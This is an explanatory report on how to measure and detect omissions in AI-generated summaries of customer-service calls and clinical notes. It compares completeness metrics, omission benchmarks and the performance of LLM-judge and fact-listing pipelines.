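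High raw agreement between graders can be misleading. Two graders who each marked a random 5% of facts as critical would agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually mark a fact as ordinary. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) cites an audit of 21 LLM judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. A supplier that reports 90% agreement should also report kappa.

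Weights would matter less if models reliably kept the most important facts, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Jafari and colleagues found that models covered the few most important facts fairly well but the full set less well. In a medical study that Jiang and colleagues cite, models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety. That study used five deliberately difficult scenarios, and neither study tested summaries of conversations. The results may differ because a fact can be essential for safety without being central to the question, like a job loss mentioned during a call about a new card.

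### Minimum requirements and separate figures

If a hardship notice has any finite weight in the score, a summary can make up for omitting it by including enough routine facts. A minimum requirement prevents this. Jiang and colleagues argue that an omission critical to safety should cap the score, whatever else the answer gets right. If a bank capped completeness at 0.5 for any note that left out a legally significant remark, A and C would both score 0.5 and B would keep its 0.67.

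Wanner and colleagues define a simpler, pass-or-fail measure that flags an answer if any vital fact is missing. B would pass, while A and C would fail. Neither the cap nor this measure distinguishes losing one remark from losing all four, so the bank should also report critical recall.

A minimum requirement works best when the list of vital facts is short. For broad questions, which averaged almost ten vital facts each, Wanner and colleagues' measure flagged 87% of the ordinary answers and 91% of those from which a model had removed key information, so it was little help in finding the worst answers. For questions with a single answer, it flagged 54% and 68%, a clearer difference but still a lot of flags on ordinary answers. A bank would probably have the same problem if it classed every customer request as vital.

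Measuring recall only on vital facts was more informative than measuring it on all listed facts. For questions with a single answer, removing the key information lowered recall of all listed facts from 28% to 19% and recall of vital facts from 52% to 27%. Critical recall applies the same idea to customer calls, where the law determines much of the list of vital facts.

Even critical recall can hide a serious weakness if it combines different types of remark. The figures below are invented.

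| Type of remark | In the calls | In the summaries | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| Disputes | 300 | 294 | 98% |
| Vulnerability disclosures | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Hardship notices | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 956 | 95.6% |

A manager might be satisfied with an overall figure of 95.6% without knowing that the summariser was omitting half the hardship notices. Reporting each type separately makes the problem obvious and avoids any argument about how to weigh complaints against hardship notices.

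### Why faithfulness scores are still necessary

Suppose Summary B also included "Agent agreed to refund the late fee", which never happened. Its completeness would still be 8/12 and its critical recall 4/4. Only faithfulness would fall, from 8/8 to 8/9 if each fact counts as one claim. The error could still harm the customer, because a colleague might close the complaint, believing the bank had already settled it.

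Medical research suggests that checklists often miss consequential errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into AI answers to medical questions and scored both versions against the same checklist. The score often didn't change, and in one example it stayed the same after a hundredfold increase in a dose. When clinicians reviewed a sample of the altered answers, they judged in about 80% of reviews that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The checklists worked best when they checked the fact that was wrong, but nobody can list every possible error in advance. The same limitation applies to customer service, where a model could invent a refund, a promise or a payment date.

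Optimising mainly for completeness can make fabrications more likely. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training models to improve their checklist scores made the answers more complete but less factual. A bank that tunes its summariser to keep more complaints should therefore check whether it has also started recording complaints that customers never made.

A score that rewards only coverage also favours long notes. A copy of the whole transcript would get full marks for completeness, critical recall and faithfulness, but a colleague with a caller waiting wouldn't read it. Longer text isn't always much more complete. On one set of questions in Jafari and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact it should have covered and reached 44% recall. GPT-4o-mini made about five and reached 43%, with a larger share of its claims supported. Both are older,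 smaller models, but the comparison shows that a model can improve by making better choices about what to include.

Length therefore works better as a limit than as part of an average. A bank could cap notes at the longest length its staff will realistically read, reject any summariser that invents too much, and choose among the rest by critical recall for each type of remark. Under a limit of 80 words, Summary A would gain nothing from being shorter than Summary B.

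## Which benchmarks test for omissions?

A company can calculate critical recall only if it already knows which legally significant remarks each conversation contains. A benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers) would provide that information and let companies compare summarisers on the same calls. A limited search found no public benchmark that tests whether summaries keep complaints or hardship notices, though it did not include separate searches for collections or vulnerability calls. The closest benchmarks use customer-service chats, medical consultations, court cases, poems and questions about photographs.

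Few researchers seem to work on omissions. For *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter (2026) searched the papers from EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, and found 64 about hallucination (the field's usual word for fabrication) and one about omission. In an archive of papers from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. A quick keyword search will miss work that uses terms such as "coverage" or "completeness", as several newer benchmarks do, but the imbalance is still large. Reiter also quotes Oukelman and colleagues (2025), who found the same neglect in medicine, where most datasets deal with incorrect or invented content.

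### Conversations and their summaries

*Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduces OLDS, one of the oldest omission benchmarks and the closest to customer service. OLDS contains about 35,000 conversations from five existing collections. One collection, TweetSumm, has 1,099 customer-service dialogues of roughly 240 words each, with human-written summaries of about 48 words.

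Those human summaries determine what counts as an omission. Software finds the turns of the conversation that best match the human summary, then those that best match a model's summary. A turn is an omission if it matches only the human summary, or if it matches both but the model's summary lacks one of the key words that the human summary took from it.

In one example, Adam tells Karen he is worried about their friend May. The human summary includes his worry. The model's summary mentions May's depression, her refusal to see a specialist and Karen's plan to ask a friend for advice, but not that anyone is worried, so Adam's remark counts as omitted. Like the note "late fee discussed", the model's summary includes the topic but not how the speaker feels about it.

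Three annotators checked 200 examples from each collection and accepted about 95% of them. Almost 90% of the TweetSumm summaries left out something the human summary included. That figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the summarisers were small models from 2020 or earlier and a single missing word could count as an omission.

Zou and colleagues also trained models to find the omitted turns without seeing the human summary. On TweetSumm, the best model found 52% of them, and 47% of the turns it flagged were real omissions. Omissions were harder to find in better summaries, probably because those summaries had already covered the obvious points. Giving a model the omitted turns helped it write a better summary, but wrongly flagged turns hurt the summary more than missed ones did.

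*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) rates the importance of omitted facts without using a human-written summary. GPT-4 extracts the facts from a medical consultation, checks which ones the summary left out, and lists up to ten diagnoses the patient might have. It then sorts the facts into critical, important and other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for omitting them. It also groups facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. Under this grouping, the penalty for omitting a fact is 1 divided by the number of facts in its group. Each omitted fact receives the largest penalty it qualifies for, and the score is the sum of these penalties.

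One patient in the study complains of tiredness and dizziness. Her summary leaves out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three minor facts (0.1 each), for a total of 1.8. One of the minor facts, a trip to the mountains of Vermont, could be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease.

The grouping would be useful for customer calls too. "I've lost my job" and "I can't make the next payment" both point to hardship, so a summary that kept either one might still lead a colleague to ask about it. If the customer gave only one sign of hardship and the summary left it out, the colleague would have no reason to ask.

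The version published in 2025 reports results for eight summarisers on 118 test conversations. GPT-4's summaries left out an average of 3.7 facts and Llama 2's left out 9.8, though GPT-4 was also the judge. For GPT-4's summaries, neither ROUGE nor BERTScore correlated significantly with the omissions. Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with the system 80% of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact and 89% of the time on its importance, but they saw some of the system's answers before giving their own.

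MED-OMIT's main score is based on a model's rating of how relevant a fact is to the diagnoses, so it depends a good deal on the model's judgment. It does not test whether removing the fact changes the diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues also explored a more direct test, which compares the diagnoses a model reaches from the conversation with those it reaches from the summary.

### Deleting text on purpose

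*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify lines deleted from a text. The researchers removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code, producing 4,302 test items. Because they made the deletions themselves, they knew exactly which lines were missing, so the correct answers were not open to dispute. Each model received the original and shortened versions together and had to list the missing lines. Every line counted equally, regardless of its importance.

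The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71% on F1, which combines the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. Inserted lines were much easier to find. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter to the poems, all three models they tested scored close to 99.5%, but the same three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% when lines were deleted instead.

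Scores rose when a marker showed where each missing line had been. Llama 4 Maverick's average, for example, went from 40% to 62%. Fu and colleagues suspect a weakness in the transformer, the design behind most language models, because its attention mechanism retrieves things that are in the text and a gap contains nothing to retrieve. Fox and colleagues point out that the marker doesn't help with real summaries, because anyone who knew where to put it would already have found the omission.

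Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering improved their scores by only 7.9% on average. The reasoning added about 8,000 tokens, nearly three times the length of a typical document, which would be expensive for a company with thousands of calls a day. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for a bank because the omission it most needs to find may be a single remark missing from an otherwise good note.

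All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably score higher. Even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would be weak evidence that a model can find omissions in call notes, because a simple program could get one by comparing the two texts line by line. That program would fail on a summary, which leaves out most of the conversation by design and rewords the rest. The 500-pair clinical benchmark that Fox and colleagues built in 2026 is closer to the task of checking call notes.

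VITALERRORS focuses on the most important information in an answer. Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer. One copy omits the piece of information GPT-4o judged most important, and the other falsifies it. For example, when asked which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, GPT-4o first identified him as Apache. The copy with the omission leaves out that sentence but keeps the rest, about his role as a warrior and spiritual figure. Like Summary A, it reads well but lacks the information the reader needs.

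Wanner and colleagues used the altered answers to test scoring methods, not to rank models. FActScore barely changed after such omissions in answers to either single-answer or open-ended questions. On the open-ended ones, it fell from 83.62 to 83.58.

However, the deletions removed almost a third of the claims in answers to open-ended questions, reducing the average from 29 to 20, partly because deleting a sentence removes everything else in it. A checker could do well on VITALERRORS by noticing that so much is missing, and still fail on a call note that has lost only "she can't pay on the 14th".

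### Checking a text against a list

In court judgments, as in long customer calls, most of the text isn't what the reader needs. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) uses 1,049 Canadian cases in which annotators marked the sentences that set out the legal issue, the reasons and the conclusion. Such sentences make up less than 8% of the cases but two-thirds of the human-written summaries. A model splits the important arguments into single facts, and an LLM judge labels each fact as covered, omitted or misstated in the summary being tested.

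Eight openly available models summarised the cases. The best had an average coverage of 0.725, where 1 is complete. It omitted 27.8% of the facts and misstated 3.2%, so an accuracy check would have found only about one in ten of its failures. The human summaries, which serve as the upper limit, scored 0.982. On 40 scientific articles, where arguments fill about three-quarters of the sentences, the best model scored 0.806, very close to the human summaries' 0.813. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better on the legal cases.

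The models kept conclusions better than issues or reasons. A model that summarized calls the same way would record that the agent refunded a fee but leave out why the customer was angry about it.

Experts don't find it easy to judge coverage either. Two legal experts rated 90 summaries on a four-point scale, and their weighted kappa was 0.46. It rose to 0.605 after Elaraby and Litman removed the three summaries on which the experts differed by more than one point. ARC's scores correlated with the experts' average ratings at 0.593, only a little better than an adapted FActScore (0.549) or ROUGE-1 (0.539). *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) still applies ARC to methods for making small models keep more of a judgment's arguments.

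Chen and colleagues derived their tiers of essential, useful and background facts from GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7 out of 100. Its score rose to 73.7 when the question named the object, so some of the shortfall came from failing to recognise what was in the picture. The 14 models ranked in the same order whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8 judged them.

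A model researched each question on the web and drafted the checklist, and human annotators then corrected it. Chen and colleagues found that a general pool of annotators could not improve on the drafts, so they used a small team they had trained. A bank should probably expect the same and have people who know the complaint rules write its checklist.

GAMUT's checklists contain strict lists, which require every item, and flexible lists, which require only some. For example, an answer about which dishes use an ingredient might need any two of seven examples. A customer's complaints belong on a strict list, since a summary that included two of three would still omit one.

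Dejl and colleagues tested their comprehensiveness metrics on answers based on source texts that contradict each other, which avoided the need to make lists by hand. An answer that reflects only one side should score lower than one that reflects both, and the researchers knew in advance which sides each answer covered. The best combination of metric and model met such expectations 85% of the time. A summary of a dispute can be one-sided in the same way, for example if it gives the bank's explanation of a £60 payment but omits the customer's denial that she made it.

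They then used two of the metrics to score answers to 500 questions from Reddit. The most complete answers, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 with the question-answering method and 0.83 when a model listed what was covered and what was missing. Both methods scored the same answers, so the difference comes entirely from the method.

### Who decides what matters?

| Benchmark | Material | Why a fact counts as important |
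|---|---|---|
| OLDS | Chats, emails and meetings | A person put it in a summary |
| ARC | Court cases and scientific articles | People marked it as part of the argument |
| MED-OMIT | Medical consultations | It bears on a simulated diagnosis |
| GAMUT | Questions about photographs | It is on a checklist that a model drafted and people corrected |
| Comprehensiveness metrics | Answers based on several texts | A model rated it relevant to the question |
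| VITALERRORS | Answers to general questions | GPT-4o chose it as the most important |
| AbsenceBench | Poems, numbers and code | Every line counts |

Human labels can capture things that are hard to write as a rule, such as sarcasm, but they also reflect the labeller's habits and blind spots. The people who summarised the TweetSumm dialogues probably did not apply any regulator's definition of a complaint. Even specialists differ, as the customer advocate and the hardship team did in ASIC's review of home lenders.

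*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice from language models, uses a rubric written in advance that lists six to eight critical actions for each scenario. It scores omissions separately from wrong statements. The omission scale runs from 0, when the user has a workable way to solve the problem, to 4, when the model refuses to engage. A score of 3 means the model offers only help that the user has already said they can't get. A bank could grade case notes in a similar way, by whether the next colleague still has enough information to do the right thing.

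A bank that based its rubric on the law would still have to add the indirect phrasings that customers use, and leaving this to a model would be risky. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models recovered only 10–15% of them, yet they readily suggested additions to complete lists. More capable models suggested more additions but were no better at finding the missing answers.

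A bank can test for consequential omissions by comparing the decisions of staff who read only the summary with those of staff who read the whole conversation. Each group decides whether to open a complaint or a hardship case. For a vulnerability disclosure, they decide whether to treat the customer differently, for example by writing instead of phoning. The two groups have to be different people, because nobody can forget a transcript they have just read.

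This kind of test can catch remarks that a summary includes but weakens. For example, "Customer mentioned changes at work" might satisfy a lenient checklist item about job loss, but few readers would open a hardship case based on it.

Comparing staff who read transcripts with staff who read only summaries can fail to reveal omissions, because staff can miss a hardship notice even when they have the full conversation. Suppose specialists agree that 100 calls contain a hardship notice. Staff with the transcripts open a case for 75 of them, and staff with only the summaries open a case for 70 of those 75. The comparison suggests that the summaries lost five notices, but 30 customers get no hardship case when staff use the summaries. Both groups missed 25 of those 30, so the comparison would not detect an omission in any of those 25 summaries.

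A yes-or-no decision can also hide lost detail. If a summary kept the credit-card customer's anger about the fee but not her hours on hold, a colleague would still open a complaint, but the person handling it might never look into the waiting times. The test also needs calls with no complaint or hardship notice. Otherwise, a summariser that invented hardship in every call, or a reader who opened a case every time, would get full marks.

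A rubric based on the law that specialists apply to real conversations is therefore the best starting point for complaints and hardship. Their labels make it possible to count the 25 notices that both groups missed. The effect-based test is worth adding because it measures whether a note is worded clearly enough for someone to act on it.

### Why customer calls are missing

Parts of a suitable benchmark exist in separate datasets. TweetSumm has customer-service conversations with summaries, and OLDS adds omission labels, but those labels don't identify complaints.

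*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) introduces VICEBENCH, a set of 2,500 complaint scenarios in 184 categories, based on public exchanges between customers and companies on X. It tests how well AI agents handle complaints, not how well they summarise them. The scenarios cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride hailing and delivery, but not banks.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) concerns banks and includes prompts for rating written complaints by the severity of the financial harm and by how clearly the customer alleges a specific error. These ratings would be useful labels for a benchmark of summaries. But each text is itself a complaint, so the texts can't show whether a summariser would keep a complaint that a customer made in passing while ordering a new card.

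Privacy is probably the main obstacle. Companies hold the recordings, which contain names, account details and sometimes health information. Schumacher and colleagues used a public set of medical conversations because other researchers could not have repeated the work with chats protected by US health privacy law. Airbnb, NatWest and Observe.AI could study real customer contacts because they already had access to them.

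Removing personal details is the usual way to protect privacy, but it can also remove the evidence of hardship. The credit-card customer's panic attacks are sensitive health information, but the summary needs to include them. Public posts are a poor substitute for private calls about debt, because someone who complains about an airline on X may not want to post that they can't pay their mortgage.

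Calls would be hard to label even if a bank released them. A benchmark for both Britain and Australia might need to label an email like Mr Davis's differently for each country, and some remarks would be arguable in either. Banks also have little incentive to publish calls in which their staff missed a hardship notice.

Medical researchers have avoided some of these problems by using actors as patients, and a contact centre could use actors as customers. The scripts would need care, because an actor told to play someone in hardship may state the hardship plainly, which would make the test too easy.

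## Can a language model detect what a summary left out?

Language models do little better than guessing when they read a whole note and judge whether anything is missing. They do better when they first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note, but they still miss most of the flawed notes. The most detailed evidence comes from the 500-pair medical benchmark that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026. Fox, the lead author, lists an address at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and the team designed one of the two methods it found to work. The team has published its prompts and the benchmark, so other researchers can check most of the results.

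### Making notes with a known omission

A fair test needs notes known to lack a particular fact. Tests usually take a shortcut and treat a clinician's note of the same consultation as the answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes with their transcripts and found an average of 10.7 material discrepancies per note in one public collection and 7.1 in another. More than half of the discrepancies were missing facts. In one case the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note gave a definite diagnosis. Both averages may be somewhat high, because a model did the audit to a strict standard and the first collection's notes are brief by design. Even so, if the clinician's notes each omit several facts, an AI note that omits the same facts would pass the test.

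The researchers therefore built their key from the transcripts. For each consultation, a model without access to any note listed the facts a complete note should contain and supported each with a quotation. Other models checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and gaps. On consultations the team had written, this process recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. A model then used the list to correct each clinician's note, but 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

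Each pair consists of a clean note and a copy with one change. The change adds or alters something in 202 pairs and removes a fact in 298. Removing facts was difficult because almost a third of them appeared in more than one place. When the team tried to delete every trace of a fact, 55 of 126 attempts failed verification, most often because a trace remained or the edited note read unnaturally. The benchmark therefore also includes notes that keep a fragment of the fact, and notes that lose the main statement of a fact but restate it elsewhere. Two models graded each fact's importance as critical, supporting or peripheral.

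### How ordinary judges did

An LLM judge scores the clean note and the flawed note separately. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the flawed note scores lower.

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties

Random guessing would give 0.5. One judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in another 63%. A tie counts as half, so the judge's result was 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585.

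Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. The designs differed in whether the judge checked completeness as well as faithfulness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asked it once or eight times. Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Some of this gap is to be expected because four of the designs didn't tell the judge to look for omissions, but the four that did still reached only 0.54 to 0.63.

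Paired discrimination also overstates how well a judge would work in practice, because a company checking a real note has no matched version to compare it with. The company needs to know the detection rate (the share of flawed notes the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound notes it flags by mistake).

| Judge design | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
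|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Faithfulness and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judge had a detection rate of 40.3% but also flagged almost a third of the clean notes, so a flag from it is weak evidence that anything is missing.

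Established judges were also weaker on omissions. G-Eval scored 0.890 on added or altered content and 0.568 on omissions, and Composo's own production judge scored 0.886 and 0.518. Composo had written in that judge's prompt that omissions are not errors.

The team also ran two of the designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Omissions were again much harder to detect, with paired discrimination of 0.55 and 0.68, against 0.95 and 0.96 for added or altered content. However, in a single call, the better design flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones. None of the GPT-5.4 designs came close to this. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so either the model or the extra reasoning could explain the improvement. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which might detect more.

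### What didn't help, and what reasoning added

Asking the judge to check completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average. Replacing the yes-or-no answer with a score had about the same effect, and asking the judge eight times added about 0.04. None of these changes made the judge usable on single notes. The broader instruction made it flag more notes, both with and without omissions, and scoring made it flag fewer of both.

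Fox and colleagues tried three versions of Composo's production prompt and found that asking for omissions explicitly improved detection slightly. The original prompt flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting the statement that omissions aren't errors lowered this to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, above the 10% that the team considered the most a real deployment could tolerate.

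They then used software to rewrite the prompts with a method called GEPA, in which a model reads a judge's mistakes and proposes a new prompt, and the software keeps it if it scores better. In the most careful of three attempts, the team chose the winning prompts on 20 consultations and tested them once on 47 others. One prompt, for checking individual facts, gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the first group but lost 2.3 on the second. Another, for judging whole notes, gained 7.3 points on the first group but only 0.4 on the second. A bank that tuned its checker on a few dozen calls could easily mistake a chance gain for a real improvement in the same way.

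The team later discovered a flaw in these searches. The judge had no reasoning budget and could write at most 1,024 tokens, which was not enough to follow the first search's prompt to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each. When the team allowed the judge to reason, with a limit of 12,000 tokens, the same prompt's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669.

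Reasoning helped some prompts more than others. It raised a plain scoring judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670, but raised that of a handwritten prompt with eight worked examples only from 0.635 to 0.649. It also improved the detection of added and altered content, so the gap between detecting those errors and detecting omissions remained.

### Listing the facts first

"Is anything missing?" gives a model no particular text to look for, which is also the difficulty that AbsenceBench exposed with deleted lines. "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" does. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that turns the first question into many of the second kind:

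1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model drops unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades.
4. The second model looks again for the absent facts. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact.
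5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% (3 of 112) of those without one. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to check.

The other method that worked is the evolved prompt from the first search, run with a reasoning budget. In a single call, the model does the same listing and checking and scores the note, and the software flags anything below a perfect 10. This method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission, 58.9% of the notes with a critical omission, and 6.2% of the clean notes. The team used only the score, so a flag doesn't tell the reviewer which fact to look for.

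One run of the evolved prompt costs about $0.046 per note, compared with $0.45 for the pipeline. But the 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote of three runs, which would cost about $0.14. Single runs detected slightly more, but with false alarm rates of up to 9.8%.

Neither detection rate is high. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in AI-drafted messages, so the methods may be roughly as good as a human reviewer on a comparable task.

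A further experiment separated the effect of having a list from the effect of checking each item. When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Adding a reasoning budget raised it to 0.699. A simpler version of the pipeline, with no grades but a separate verdict on every fact, reached 0.786 without reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model judge each fact separately.

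The list of facts to check for also has to be realistic. A deliberately simple version extracted about 62 facts per consultation without filtering them, then flagged any note that was missing at least one. It flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

### Why one missing fact beats an average

As with a completeness score for a long call, one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the pipeline's average. Notes with an omission averaged 0.929, and clean notes averaged only 0.953 because they also lacked some of the listed facts. Ordinary variation between notes easily hides a difference that small.

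On the 47 consultations the team had held out, averaging the verdicts and applying a threshold caught 7.6% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, at the same false alarm rate. The team thought of this rule after seeing those results, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the rule also caught 27.8% of the omissions in the rest of the benchmark, which the team had not used to devise it.

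The rule depends on keeping the critical list short. When the team extended the rule to supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes. The grades are also debatable. A physician on the team reviewed ten facts that had triggered the rule and considered all ten clinically important, but at first called only one critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician called six critical.

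The pipeline's average scored only 0.661 on added or altered content, so a company using it would still need a separate faithfulness check. The evolved prompt, which checks in both directions, scored 0.978.

### When part of the fact survives

Both methods performed much worse when part of the missing fact remained in the note. The pipeline figures below come from the 47 held-out consultations, and the evolved prompt figures come from the whole test set.

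| What survives in the note | Flagged by the evolved prompt | Flagged by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 of 150 (53.3%) | 21 of 62 (33.9%) |
| A fragment of the fact | 24 of 86 (27.9%) | 6 of 36 (16.7%) |
| A full restatement elsewhere | 4 of 57 (7.0%) | 0 of 33 |

For restatements, the evolved prompt flagged flawed notes about as often as clean ones. The pipeline also missed all 57 restatements in the test set.

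Fox and colleagues accept that an omission loses the least information when the note still states the fact somewhere, and it is reasonable to object that such a note isn't deficient. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a reader who looks only where the fact belongs would miss it. This matters a lot if software reads one field, and much less if a colleague reads six lines from top to bottom.

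### Notes from commercial products

Planted omissions are tidier than real ones, so the team ran three checkers on notes from commercial medical scribes, taken from the census that Fox and colleagues released at the same time. The sample consisted of all 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 with no error found in the census.

| Checker | Benchmark: detected | Benchmark: false alarms | Real notes: detected | Real notes: false alarms |
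|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Detection rose for all three checkers, but so did false alarms. Real notes lack more facts in general, with the pipeline finding 2.0 absent per note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. The true false-alarm rates may be lower, because the census could have missed omissions that the checkers correctly flagged.

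The evolved prompt needed a new threshold. When the team flagged only scores below 8, the prompt detected 32.2% of the omissions (28 of 87 notes) with 5.2% false alarms. It caught only two more omissions than the best ordinary judge, but wrongly flagged 9 notes instead of 17. The team chose the new threshold on the same notes it then used to measure performance, which tends to make the result look better than it is. At the original threshold, false alarms ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products, so a company that changes its summariser would have to set the threshold again.

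The pipeline's flags were more informative. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it identified a fact that matched the confirmed omission. The team determined matches by shared words, so the count is rough, but the flags would usually have pointed a reviewer to the omitted fact.

### Is the test circular?

The benchmark defines an omission by listing facts from the transcript, and the pipeline detects omissions the same way, with the same model extracting the facts in both. The pipeline might therefore do well because it resembles the benchmark, without being better at finding the omissions that matter to clinicians.

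Fox and colleagues reply that the simple version with 62 facts used different prompts and a different extraction model, yet matched the pipeline's paired discrimination (0.801) when they scored notes by the share of facts covered. They add that the extraction process recovered 99.4% of the facts on lists people had written. A physician also examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time.

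The first reply shows that the result doesn't depend on shared prompts or a shared model. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the simple version also works from a list of facts, and the benchmark favours that approach. The physician's verdicts are more independent of the method, but there are only ten, and the physician is one of the authors. The commercial notes are probably the best answer because nobody planted their omissions, but the evolved prompt's advantage on them was much smaller once it had a workable threshold. No independent clinician has yet labelled the benchmark's omissions. The evidence that ordinary judges are weak is therefore stronger than the evidence for how large the improvement is.

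### Evidence from other tasks

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when it tested whether judges could tell if a chatbot's answer to a medical question left out something important. The judges were Llama 3.3, the medical model OpenBioLLM and GPT-5 Mini. The test used one set of 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed for omissions and another of 1,281 from a public benchmark.

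The study measures performance by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random incomplete answer as less complete than a random complete one, with ties counting half. As with paired discrimination, guessing would score 0.5. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and from 0.50 to 0.66 on the second, excluding one checklist test whose answer key a model had produced in much the same way. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work.

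Adding worked examples to the prompt greatly raised some judges' F1 scores. With the simplest rubric, Llama's went from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues attribute such gains to the judges flagging more answers, not to better judgement. That does not fully explain Llama's gain, since its AUC also rose, from 0.53 to 0.63. But GPT-5 Mini's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58 with the same change, so adding examples did not reliably improve judgement.

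A judge could correctly flag an answer as incomplete for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both considered an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time, according to a model that compared their explanations. In one case about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights falling on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about contractions and pre-eclampsia. A company that counts only correct flags could miss this problem, and its staff might fix the wrong part of a note.

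Checklists didn't help on the first set, where a model had to write them, and AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three judges. Fox and colleagues got a different result, but their models could take the facts from a transcript. A judge of medical advice has to know what a good answer would contain. Checking a call summary is more like checking a medical note, because whatever is missing from the summary is in the conversation.

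Fox and colleagues name one study as contrary evidence, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026), which examined mental-health chatbots. One existing method tested in the study found 16% of omissions and no fabrications. But the study's own classifiers, which combine a judge's scores with 15 features such as hedging and professional tone, did better on fabrications, with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.85 for fabrications and 0.59 to 0.64 for omissions.

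F1 is a poor way to compare how well judges detect omissions and fabrications, because it depends on how common each error is. In the public dataset that Hussain and colleagues used, 511 of 994 replies had omissions and 243 had fabrications. A checker that flagged every reply would have an F1 of about 0.68 for omissions and 0.39 for fabrications. The study is therefore weak evidence that omissions are easier for judges to detect than fabrications.

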